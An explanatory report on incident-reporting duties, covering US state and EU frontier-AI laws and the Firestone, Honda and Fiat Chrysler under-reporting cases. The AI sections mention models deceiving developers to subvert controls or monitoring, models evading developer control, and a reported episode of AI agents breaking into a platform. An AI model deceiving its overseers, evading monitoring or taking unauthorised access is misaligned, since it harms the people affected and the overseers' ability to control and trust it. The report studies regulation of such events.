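# How regulators discover unreported or misreported incidents

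## Reporting duties and how they are broken

Many safety laws require companies to report their own accidents to the government. In the United States, carmakers must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, data on claims that their vehicles killed or injured someone. Airlines and medical device makers must send comparable reports to their own regulators, and since January 2026 the companies that train the most capable AI models have had to send them to the state of California. A reporting duty is an obligation like these to tell a named authority about a defined type of incident within a set time. A company commits a reporting violation if it files nothing, files late, or files an incomplete or misleading report.

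Regulators seldom see an incident themselves, so they depend on the company for the facts. The company may have reasons to withhold them, since a report can lead to a recall, a lawsuit or an investigation. Regulators therefore often learn of a violation from someone else.

### The parts of a reporting duty

Every reporting duty specifies who must report, what event triggers a report, when the time limit starts and who receives the report. The duty usually falls on the manufacturer or developer, because it holds the data. Lawmakers often exempt small companies, or impose the duty on all companies but penalize only large ones.

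The trigger includes a reporting threshold, the level of harm or risk above which a company must report. A low threshold can overwhelm an authority with trivial reports. But if companies need to report only deaths and enormous losses, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the government will learn little that it would not have known anyway.

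The event that starts the reporting period matters more than the number of days allowed. Suppose the period starts when a company "discovers" an incident. If engineers see odd entries in a log and the company's lawyers take six weeks to agree on what the entries mean, the company can argue that it discovered the incident at the end of the six weeks. If the period instead starts when the company has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, it keeps running while the lawyers deliberate.

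How a report is handled depends on who receives it. A specialist regulator with engineers and inspectors can check a company's account, but an emergency office that takes reports through a web form may not be able to.

### Five situations that look alike from outside

An authority may lack an accurate and timely report of an incident for five reasons. The company may have known the incident was reportable and never reported it. It may have reported late. It may have reported misleadingly, for instance by describing a collision but leaving out the injury. It may have judged that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Or it may not have known about the incident.

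Failing to report, reporting late and filing a misleading report are all clear violations, but they leave different evidence. If a company files nothing, the authority has no record of the incident. If it files late, the report shows the filing date, but the date the company learned of the incident is usually in its internal messages. If it files a misleading report, the authority can compare that report with other records.

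Most disputes concern incidents that the company judged to be below the reporting threshold. The law lets the company make the first decision, and the company normally doesn't have to tell anyone when it decides that an incident need not be reported. To outsiders, an honest judgment looks the same as concealment. If the incident is later discovered, the company can defend its reading of the statute, and this defense may well succeed where the wording is vague.

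If the reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, a company that never learns of it has not broken the duty, so the duty alone gives it no reason to look hard. Arnold and Llerena describe a version of this problem for AI, in which a developer gains by assessing less if only a risk assessment can trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. A separate duty to monitor and keep records partly solves the problem. The recitals of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, give a practical reason for such a duty: information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and the company may have lost or overwritten relevant data by the time it becomes aware of the incident.

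### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report every "critical safety incident", a term with four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
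2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder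 or theft.

Except for deception by a model, every category requires that harm has already happened. If someone steals the weights of a leading model but has not yet hurt anyone with them, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the access category. The legislature chose this late in the bill's passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists the concessions to opponents, which include narrowing certain incident categories to events that result in harm, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

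A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Smaller frontier developers must make the same reports but face no civil penalty under the act for withholding them.

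The state's form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A report can therefore be accurate and still omit most of what an investigator would want. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That rule could apply to a dishonest incident report, but it would be harder to use against one that is merely brief.

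New York and Illinois copied California's four categories almost word for word. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* amends a bill passed in 2025. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendment, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed, brought the law closer to California's but kept a much shorter deadline. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same 72-hour limit as New York's.

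| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Limit for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | state emergency management agency and Attorney General |
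| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Reporting duty applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| First yearly summary of incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by prolonging an internal inquiry. But the duty to report still applies only if the developer has learned the facts, so a developer that never examined its logs has a defense in all three states.

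New York's office can also write rules, including rules that call for more information after an incident. California has no equivalent for incident reports. Its Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audit clause covers the section of the act on safety frameworks and public disclosures, not the separate section on incident reporting, so an auditor need not check directly whether the developer filed every report it owed.

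All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The legislatures wanted to protect trade secrets and security, which is a defensible reason. But a journalist or researcher who learns of an incident cannot use a records request to find out whether the developer reported it, or what the report said. The yearly summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. Members of the public can also submit incident reports. In California they use the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

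Disputes over the reporting threshold will concentrate on the category for deceptive models, because people can disagree about what counts as deception by a machine, what an evaluation was "designed to elicit", and whether one event demonstrates a higher risk of mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot answer these questions without the investigation that a report should set off. They conclude that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 episode in which its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that EU law did require a report.

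### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, which accounts of the law often confuse. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in effect the most capable ones. Any model trained on more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to this group. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of machines. Both duties concern a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is far lower than 50 casualties, but it also requires a harmful result.

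Article 55 requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article, as reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, sets no number of days. The day limits in press and law-firm accounts come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which providers may use to show compliance. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*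 (2025). A provider that has not signed the Code must still report without undue delay but has no fixed deadline.

Signatories must also report much more detail than the American states require, including a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of root causes. These specific requirements make misleading omissions easier to identify. The Code is less helpful for deciding which incidents must be reported. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

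Article 73 sets its own time limits, which remain in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 (European Commission, *Article 73*). A provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer (the organization using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it follows up with a complete one. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later findings about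 the cause. The three state laws have no rule about preserving evidence.

Article 55, one of the two European duties, has applied since August 2, 2025. Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so in practice it will probably produce few reports until the duties for high-risk systems apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not address Article 55, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

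The maximum European fine depends on the company's revenue. Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Member states set the penalties for breaching Article 73 under Article 99, which has the same ceiling for the main duties of high-risk providers. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that ceiling is $300 million, while none of the three American states can seek more than $1 million for a first failure to report.

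### Waiting for reports and asking for records

California's Office of Emergency Services depends mostly on the reports it receives. SB 53 requires it to run a reporting portal and review submissions, but gives it no power to order a developer to hand over logs or internal messages. The European Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models and seek access to the models themselves. These powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). NHTSA has long been able to demand documents from carmakers. Regulators with such powers can check whether a company has failed to report an incident, but only if they have some reason to suspect it and know roughly what to ask for.

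Regulators tend to get their reason to suspect an unreported or misreported incident from people who hold their own record of the same events. Insurers see claims about one product increase. Journalists collect complaints from local victims and lawyers, and a plaintiff in a lawsuit can compel a company to produce internal documents through civil discovery. Engineers inside the company know what it tested and when. Police officers write crash reports, and vehicles record data and send it to their makers. Victims of computer intrusions can find traces on their own machines, and outside researchers sometimes find an AI agent's activity on the public internet before its developer has told anyone about it.

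## Firestone tires: warnings from an insurer and a television station

On August 9, 2000, Bridgestone/Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires whose tread could peel away at high speed. About 6.5 million of them were still on the road. Most of the deaths involved the Ford Explorer, a sport utility vehicle that came with these tires from the factory. The Los Angeles Times (2000) analyzed the 80 fatal accidents reported to NHTSA by that September and found that all but 10 involved Explorers. In most of the accidents, the vehicle had rolled over.

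An insurance company employee had told NHTSA about the pattern two years before the recall. The agency opened an investigation only after a local television station covered the story. Ford and Firestone had much more evidence than the insurer or the station, but US law at the time did not require them to report most of it.

### Sam Boyden's e-mail

State Farm, the largest car insurer in the United States, covered about one car in five. Sam Boyden gathered and analyzed claims data at its Illinois headquarters. He described his warnings under oath to the House Committee on Commerce (2001), which held hearings in September 2000 on the Firestone recall.

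State Farm's local claims staff would phone Boyden's office when they noticed something odd, usually to ask whether a recall or investigation was already under way. In June 1998 one of them called about tread separation on a Firestone ATX tire. Three more called about the same problem in July. Boyden searched his office's records and found earlier cases, bringing the total to 21. Fourteen involved Explorers from the 1991 to 1995 model years, and two people had died. He saw no similar pattern with any other tire.

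On July 22, 1998, Boyden spoke to NHTSA by phone and then e-mailed it these figures. Nobody replied about the tires. He raised them again by phone in the summer of 1999, adding 10 cases from late 1998, and once more that December, when an agency employee called him about other matters. By then he had about 35 more cases. Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired the hearing, put the total at 66.

### Why NHTSA did not act

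Sue Bailey, who had run NHTSA for three weeks, first testified that an employee had analyzed the e-mail in 1998 and written a memo about it. Tauzin then told her that someone at the agency had written the memo in August 2000 to reconstruct events. The employee had told the committee's investigators that he did not remember receiving the e-mail. Bailey accepted the correction. The agency also had no record of Boyden's later calls. Quite possibly, nobody at NHTSA ever considered the warning on its merits.

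Bailey nonetheless defended the outcome. The 21 claims covered about eight years, Firestone had made more than 40 million of the tires, and all types of tires sometimes fail. By the end of 1999, NHTSA had received only 46 reports of its own over nine years.

This answer is reasonable for the first e-mail but not for the later calls. Twenty-one claims in eight years is fewer than three a year, while Boyden's updates added 45 in less than a year and a half. The eight-year average hid that increase. The figures also came from a single insurer, whose local staff were not required to phone in cases, so the real number was higher. Clarence Ditlow, director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, testified that NHTSA often opened investigations on as few as two complaints, and normally did so when several complaints involved deaths.

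State Farm's privacy policy may have made the warning easier to miss. Boyden removed policyholders' names and vehicle identification numbers before sharing cases, and he believed that NHTSA did not enter such cases in its public complaint database. If so, anyone who searched the database for Firestone failures would not have found the cases he shared.

The agency's working methods were a broader problem. The Office of Inspector General at the Transportation Department (DOT), NHTSA's parent department, examined them in its *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002). Each employee who screened complaints received about 200 a week, which left roughly 12 minutes for each, and had no set method for finding a trend. Written procedures told staff to ask insurers for information only "in rare cases". Auditors looked at 38 cases in which screeners had recommended an investigation. They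 found no sign in any of them that the screeners had consulted outside sources, apart from calling the people who had complained. Investigators declined to open 10 of the 38 cases and did not record their reasons.

### The KHOU broadcast

KHOU, a Houston television station, began looking into the tires in late November 1999 after complaints from viewers and a tip from a local attorney, according to *Treading on Danger?*, the citation for the Peabody Award the station won for the story. Reporter Anna Werner and two colleagues collected court files and accident reports from around the country, consulted tire engineers, and found more than 30 deaths.

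The station broadcast its report on February 7, 2000. NHTSA staff asked KHOU for details of the crashes and did not get them. But the publicity led other people to contact the agency, including drivers, other news organizations and plaintiffs' lawyers. NHTSA went back to Boyden too, and in April he sent a breakdown of 70 reports. On May 2 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. Bailey gave the committee these totals:

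| Date | Complaints to NHTSA | Deaths reported in them |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 46 | not stated |
| May 2, 2000 (investigation opens) | 90 | 4 |
| August 1, 2000 | 193 | 21 |
| August 9, 2000 (recall) | more than 300 | 46 |
| August 31, 2000 | 1,400 | 88 |

KHOU had found more than 30 of these deaths before its broadcast, and Representative Fred Upton said at the hearing that the government's own database of fatal crashes showed 29 deaths in Explorers with these tires by the end of 1998. According to Ditlow, NHTSA traditionally consulted that database only after opening an investigation.

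A driver whose tire comes apart may blame bad luck or a nail. A news report about the same tire on the same vehicle makes the accident look like evidence of a defect, and it may also mention an agency that takes complaints. Boyden testified that most of the people he spoke to did not know their owner's manual explained how to contact NHTSA.

Complaints that follow press coverage are a poor measure of how often a product fails, because coverage prompts more people to report. NHTSA therefore had to verify them and get data from the manufacturers. It sent detailed requests to Ford and Firestone in May, and later asked Goodyear for figures on comparable tires. On August 4 it suggested a recall, which Firestone announced five days later. At the end of August the agency asked Firestone to include more tires. The company refused, and NHTSA issued a public warning about them instead. By October 2001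 the death toll had passed 200, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General.

### What the companies and lawyers knew

Firestone received 16 claims for injury or damage from these tires in 1992 and 772 in 1999, according to figures that members of Congress cited at the House hearing. When NHTSA opened its investigation, the company had 193 claims for personal injury and 2,288 for property damage on file and was a defendant in 66 lawsuits, but the agency learned of these claims and lawsuits only when it asked.

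Firestone officials said the evidence was in financial reports that the company's engineers did not routinely examine, the Los Angeles Times reported. Ford found the trend when it analyzed those reports in July 2000. The officials may well be right about the engineers, but other people in both companies had been discussing the tires for at least two years. A Ford dealer in Saudi Arabia wrote to Firestone's dealer there in 1998 about failures he had first raised in mid-1997, and asked whether there had to be "a fatality before any action is taken". An internal memo from March 1999 described a plan to offer Saudi owners new tires. According to the memo, Firestone's lawyers had "major reservations", partly because they thought the companies would have to notify the US Department of Transportation.

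Ford went ahead without Firestone. It replaced the tires on 6,800 Explorers in Saudi Arabia in August 1999, according to GoAuto (2000), an Australian motoring publication, and later ran similar campaigns in Venezuela, Colombia, Ecuador, Malaysia and Thailand. Ford did not tell NHTSA about the Saudi campaign. Bailey testified that manufacturers had to report such campaigns only if they took place in the United States, and that no rule required them to report claims or lawsuits.

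Manufacturers had a general duty to notify NHTSA and owners once they decided that a product had a safety defect. But a company that never reaches that decision has nothing to report, however many claims it receives. A deadline that starts when an AI developer "discovers" an incident has the same weakness.

Plaintiffs' lawyers knew about the failures too. Strategic Safety, a research firm in Virginia, was helping lawyers in about 100 cases against Firestone, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. In June 2001 the New York Times reported that people on the plaintiffs' side had known of the defects since 1996 and kept this from the government. Strategic Safety (2001) replied that it began investigating in 1996 but had identified only about 30 cases by 1998, all of them in public court filings or complaints to NHTSA. It said it took those cases to the national media that year. It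 added that Ford, as a defendant in most of the lawsuits, did not need a government database to learn of them.

The last point is convincing about Ford but does less to explain why NHTSA knew so little. Bailey testified that neither the lawyers nor the companies had given the agency any information about the lawsuits before it saw a trend. Strategic Safety claimed regular contact with NHTSA only in the months before May 2000, well after it had taken the story to reporters. Ditlow testified that Ford and Firestone were settling lawsuits under gag orders, so some of the people who knew most about individual crashes could not discuss them.

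### What insurers can and cannot see

After a crash, most drivers call their insurer, and few think of calling a regulator. The insurer opens a file for each loss, whatever the make of the car or tire, so it can notice when one product appears far more often than its competitors. It also has a financial reason to look for faulty products, because it can seek repayment from a manufacturer that caused a loss, a process called subrogation. State Farm's lawyer knew of at least six subrogation claims against Firestone over these tires.

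NHTSA receives far fewer complaints than manufacturers do. In a sample of 59 investigations opened in 1998, the inspector general's auditors found 483 complaints in the agency's database and 5,235 in the manufacturers' databases.

Insurers' records have serious gaps, however. An adjuster needs to establish what a loss cost and who should pay, but usually not why a tread came off. Boyden was careful to say that State Farm reported trends in claims, not defects. His office also lacked sales figures for each type of tire, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA had Firestone's claims database when it analyzed further Wilderness AT tires in October 2001, so it could compare tires of similar age from different factories. It found that those made at the Wilson and Joliette plants were failing in much the same way as the recalled ATX tires. That comparison requires knowing where each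 tire was made, but the identifying code was on the inner side of the tire, and Ditlow testified that few people who complained supplied it.

An insurer also has little commercial reason to warn anyone once it has recovered its money, and Boyden contacted NHTSA voluntarily. State Farm had only sought reimbursement from Firestone, according to Insurance Journal (2000), and a Firestone spokeswoman denied that the company had ever received a formal report of a problem from the insurer.

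### The TREAD Act

On October 11, 2000, two months after the recall, the U.S. Congress passed a vehicle safety law, the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act*. In the law review article *Don't TREAD on Me*, McDonald attributes the speed to the coming elections. Still, the act addressed several of the gaps that the hearings had exposed.

A manufacturer must now tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding on a safety campaign abroad if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. It must also report claims that a defect caused a death or serious injury. The duty to report used to depend on the company's own conclusion about a defect, but now it depends on whether the company has received a claim, which is much harder to dispute. The maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations rose from $925,000, by Ditlow's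 account, to $15 million. Anyone who lies to the government or withholds information with the specific intention of misleading it about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone can go to prison for up to 15 years. The act protects people from prosecution if they did not know that the violation would lead to such an accident and they correct the record within a reasonable time.

NHTSA published the detailed rules in July 2002. Large manufacturers file "early warning" reports every quarter, according to NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023). A carmaker that sells at least 5,000 light vehicles a year must list each claim or notice of a death or injury. It must also report totals, by model and vehicle part, of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts by the company's staff or representatives of a product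 failure), and supply copies of many of the field reports. Smaller carmakers report only deaths.

After two decades of these reports, NHTSA judged that the claims of death, injury and property damage, along with the copies of field reports, were among the most useful parts. It considered the totals of consumer complaints and field reports the least useful, and they were expensive to compile. The agency also wanted some of the data sooner, since a quarterly report can arrive months after the accident.

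The act left insurers out of the new system, so individual warnings like Boyden's remained voluntary. It did order a study of whether NHTSA should regularly collect insurers' data. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that insurers' associations responded that claims information was of little use for finding defects. One exception they named was industry-wide data on fires that did not follow a crash, which NHTSA's study also identified as possibly useful. A fire without a collision suggests a problem with the vehicle itself.

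NHTSA could also miss patterns in the new reports. Auditors were still criticizing the agency's data analysis and staffing in 2015, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). A later audit found that the agency had not fully set up and applied its risk-based process (DOT Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, 2023). NHTSA could analyze only what manufacturers sent, and Honda and Fiat Chrysler both left death and injury claims out of their early-warning reports for years.

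## Honda and Fiat Chrysler: death and injury claims missing from official reports

In November 2014 Honda told NHTSA that it had left 1,729 claims and notices of death or injury out of its early-warning reports since July 2003. It had reported 1,144 over the same eleven years, according to a question-and-answer sheet from Honda (2014). NHTSA had therefore received about two in five of the reports Honda owed it. Less than a year later, Fiat Chrysler admitted a similar failure that also went back to 2003.

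In both cases NHTSA's staff spotted a discrepancy in the data and asked the company about it. They then did not follow up with Honda for more than two and a half years.

### Two lists that did not match

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could burst and throw metal fragments at the driver. Honda had recalled cars with these inflators several times by the end of 2011, when NHTSA was reviewing the problem. For that review, Honda gave the agency a spreadsheet of the deaths and injuries it knew about. Two employees in NHTSA's defects office compared the spreadsheet with Honda's early-warning reports and found about half a dozen incidents missing from the reports.

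Investigators can find missing claims by comparing two records of the same event. A burst inflator that injured a driver appeared on the recall spreadsheet and should also have appeared in a quarterly report. Each death or injury entry in a quarterly report must give the vehicle identification number, the date and the state, so an investigator can look for the same car in both records. If the car is missing from the quarterly reports, the investigator has reason to question the company, but the omission alone does not prove a violation.

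Some mismatches have innocent explanations. Jay Joseph, of Honda's regulatory office, quickly explained two of the missing incidents. The cars were more than ten years old when the claims arrived, and the rules exempt such cars. NHTSA later asked about three people who had died in Honda's cars. According to Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014), the company had reported one of the deaths on time. Another involved a car more than ten years old, and nobody had filed a claim. Honda should have reported the third, the death of Ashley Parham in Oklahoma in 2009, but had not.

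Both lists came from Honda, whereas a cross-check normally compares a company's reports with records that someone else made. The comparison revealed the missing claims only because the spreadsheet had not passed through the software that left them out of the early-warning reports.

### Why Honda's system left claims out

In September 2014 Honda asked Thomas Klein, a lawyer at Bowman and Brooke, to find out why claims were missing from its reports. Klein's *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (2014) traced part of the problem to a date field.

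Carmakers must report written claims and notices individually, but not those they receive only orally. Many of Honda's claims began with a phone call. If a caller mentioned a death or an injury that needed medical care, customer relations staff sent a summary to the law department, where an assistant opened a file. The department's database had separate fields for the dates of oral and written claims. Honda's programmers wrote software that passed a file on for reporting only if the "written" field contained a date.

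Callers often sent a letter later, which made the claim reportable, but nobody went back to fill in the date. The assistants did not know that a blank field kept a claim out of the reports. Honda wrote them a manual in 2007 and revised it in 2011, and neither version mentioned this.

The other technical fault was in how Honda's software translated the codes for what had gone wrong. Honda used hundreds of these codes, and the software had to convert each into one of about 20 NHTSA categories. The detailed code "lack of anti-lock brakes" had an equivalent category, but the general heading "brakes" did not. If an assistant chose only the general heading, the software dropped the claim.

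Blank dates and untranslated codes accounted for 431 missing claims and notices. The other 1,298, three-quarters of the total, were missing because of how Honda read the rules. The rules require a carmaker to report a "notice received by a manufacturer" that attributes a death or injury to a possible defect. Honda took this to exclude documents that it had obtained itself. If a driver phoned to complain that an airbag had failed, and Honda's investigator then collected a police report describing the failure, Honda did not count the police report as a notice. It therefore treated the case as oral and did not report it individually.

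Honda later accepted that this reading was wrong. But it addressed the question of whether the under-reporting was deliberate, in its question-and-answer sheet, by citing "inadvertent data entry and computer programming errors", which describes only a quarter of the missing cases.

### From a phone call to a formal order

In 2011, a Honda employee noticed a problem with the date fields and thought it might affect the reports, but nobody followed up. When NHTSA's staff phoned Honda in January 2012, the company promised to investigate and report back.

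Honda did investigate, but only partly. In March 2012 a manager told staff to enter all injury claims as written claims, starting with those opened that January. Honda also pulled just over 100 older files in which both date fields were blank. This search missed files with an oral date but no written date, and all the files with untranslated codes. Honda never gave NHTSA the promised answer, and the agency apparently did not ask again.

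The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) helps explain why. NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records to check their early-warning reports, but it had never done so. The director of its defects office said it relied on an "honor system". Its staff could also request the documents behind a company's figures, but they averaged only four such requests a year from 2010 to 2014, down from 23 a year from 2006 to 2009. In another case, they discovered in November 2004 that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not reporting deaths and injuries, but took no action until September 2014.

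By the autumn of 2014, the Takata airbags had become a national scandal. Honda hired Bowman and Brooke for the audit on September 19. On October 15, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) wrote to NHTSA that Honda was failing to report claims and asked for a criminal investigation. The audit was already well under way by then, so the letter did not prompt it. Two days after the letter, Honda told the agency that it had found roughly 400 missing cases.

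NHTSA opened a formal inquiry on October 30. In the opening notice, *Honda EWR Reporting* (2014), the agency said it suspected that the failures went beyond the Takata incidents. On November 3 it issued a special order containing 34 legally binding requests for documents and sworn answers. Eight days later Klein's team began to re-examine the files it had set aside, this time counting documents that Honda had obtained itself. This raised the total from about 400 to 1,729. Honda said it had asked for the review "in the interest of transparency", but the timing suggests that the order was also a reason for it.

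*Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine*, by the product safety investigation firm Safety Research & Strategies, argues that Honda might have fixed its reporting much sooner if NHTSA had taken the reports more seriously. The dates support this, since Honda had left the informal question open since January 2012 but answered the formal order in three weeks.

In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of December 29, 2014, Honda agreed to pay $70 million, half for the missing death and injury reports and half for missing warranty data. Each $35 million penalty was the most the law allowed for a related series of violations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

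### What court files can reveal

The Center for Auto Safety had no access to Honda's database. It learned of the Parham case from a television station, which had reported that Parham's family sued Honda and that court documents showed a $5,000 settlement for her younger brother, who saw her die. Honda had filed no early-warning report of the death. The center also found a 2013 injury that Honda had not reported, although a lawyer's office had described it in a complaint that was in NHTSA's own database.

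Lawsuits can help outsiders find missing reports because the complaints are usually public. A complaint names the company, the product and the date of the accident, and a company that has received one can hardly deny knowing about the claim. NHTSA also publishes the death and injury entries from early-warning reports, without the last six digits of the vehicle identification number, so outsiders can compare these entries with the complaints without anyone's permission.

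Safety Research & Strategies used lawsuits in this way to find gaps in other companies' reports. One suit involved a tire whose tread had separated, and another involved a Harmony child seat whose apparent failure had severely injured two young children. Safety Research & Strategies said the companies had learned of the claims through the lawsuits, but their early-warning reports did not include them. After NHTSA contacted Harmony, the company reported four claims going back to 2010. A Harmony executive said he had not known about the reporting duty, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *EWR*.

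A claim settled without a lawsuit may leave no public record. The only evidence may be a letter in the company's files, and the settlement may forbid the claimant to discuss it. Klein's team reviewed only files that Honda had classified as claims without a lawsuit, so court records would have revealed few, if any, of the 1,729 cases. Honda's procedures were also better suited to lawsuits, because a lawsuit always came with a written complaint and Honda assigned a paralegal to keep the file up to date. Court records could show that Honda's reports were incomplete, but NHTSA needed Honda's own files to learn how much was missing.

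The Center for Auto Safety also compared Honda's totals with those of its competitors. In 2013 General Motors reported 1,716 death and injury claims, Toyota reported 1,774, and Honda reported 28. Such a comparison can reveal missing private claims because it does not require matching individual cases. But it is crude, since companies sell different numbers of cars and may face very different amounts of litigation. Even with the 1,729 missing cases included, Honda averaged only about 260 a year, so either most of the gap between Honda and its competitors had other causes or the audit did not find every missing case.

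### Fiat Chrysler's missing claims

In late July 2015 NHTSA notified Fiat Chrysler of "an apparent discrepancy" in the company's early-warning data, according to the agency's statement in Autoblog's *FCA US under-reported death and injury claims to NHTSA* (2015). The statement did not describe the discrepancy, and Claims Journal (2015) reported that neither side had identified the vehicles involved. NHTSA's staff may have compared two lists, as they did with Honda, or noticed an odd total. The company investigated and told the agency it had found significant under-reporting.

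In December 2015, Fiat Chrysler admitted the details of its reporting failures in NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015). Its software sometimes failed to detect when reportable information arrived or when someone updated a file. Honda had a similar problem with claims that began as phone calls and became reportable later. Fiat Chrysler had also failed to add new brands to the system. Besides deaths and injuries, it had left out some property damage claims, customer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. The agreement did not give the number of missing claims because an outside audit was still under way. Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay a civil penalty of $70 million.

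Fiat Chrysler said it was confident that it had "identified and addressed all issues" using other data, according to The Truth About Cars' *Feds To Fine Fiat Chrysler Automobiles $70M For Under-reporting Death, Injuries* (2015). This is a weak defense, because early-warning reports exist so that NHTSA can look for defects without relying on the manufacturer's judgment. Earlier in 2015, the agency had also penalized Fiat Chrysler $105 million for mishandling 23 recalls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fiat Chrysler to pay $70 million fine to U.S. government* (2015).

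### Clerical error or concealment

Klein's best evidence that Honda had made an honest mistake was that its law department had left the same date field blank in files on pressure washers, outboard motors and rototillers, which Honda had no duty to include in its early-warning reports. Someone trying to hide car injuries would have had no reason to do that. The unreported car claims also involved many different faults, were roughly proportional to each model's sales, and mostly concerned minor injuries. Honda had already told NHTSA about the burst Takata inflators in these files through the airbag investigation.

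This makes a deliberate scheme to leave the date fields blank unlikely. But Klein based these comparisons on 396 files from the first review and did not repeat them for the 1,298 cases that Honda had excluded because of how it read the rules. His firm was also not a fully independent auditor, because it already worked for Honda.

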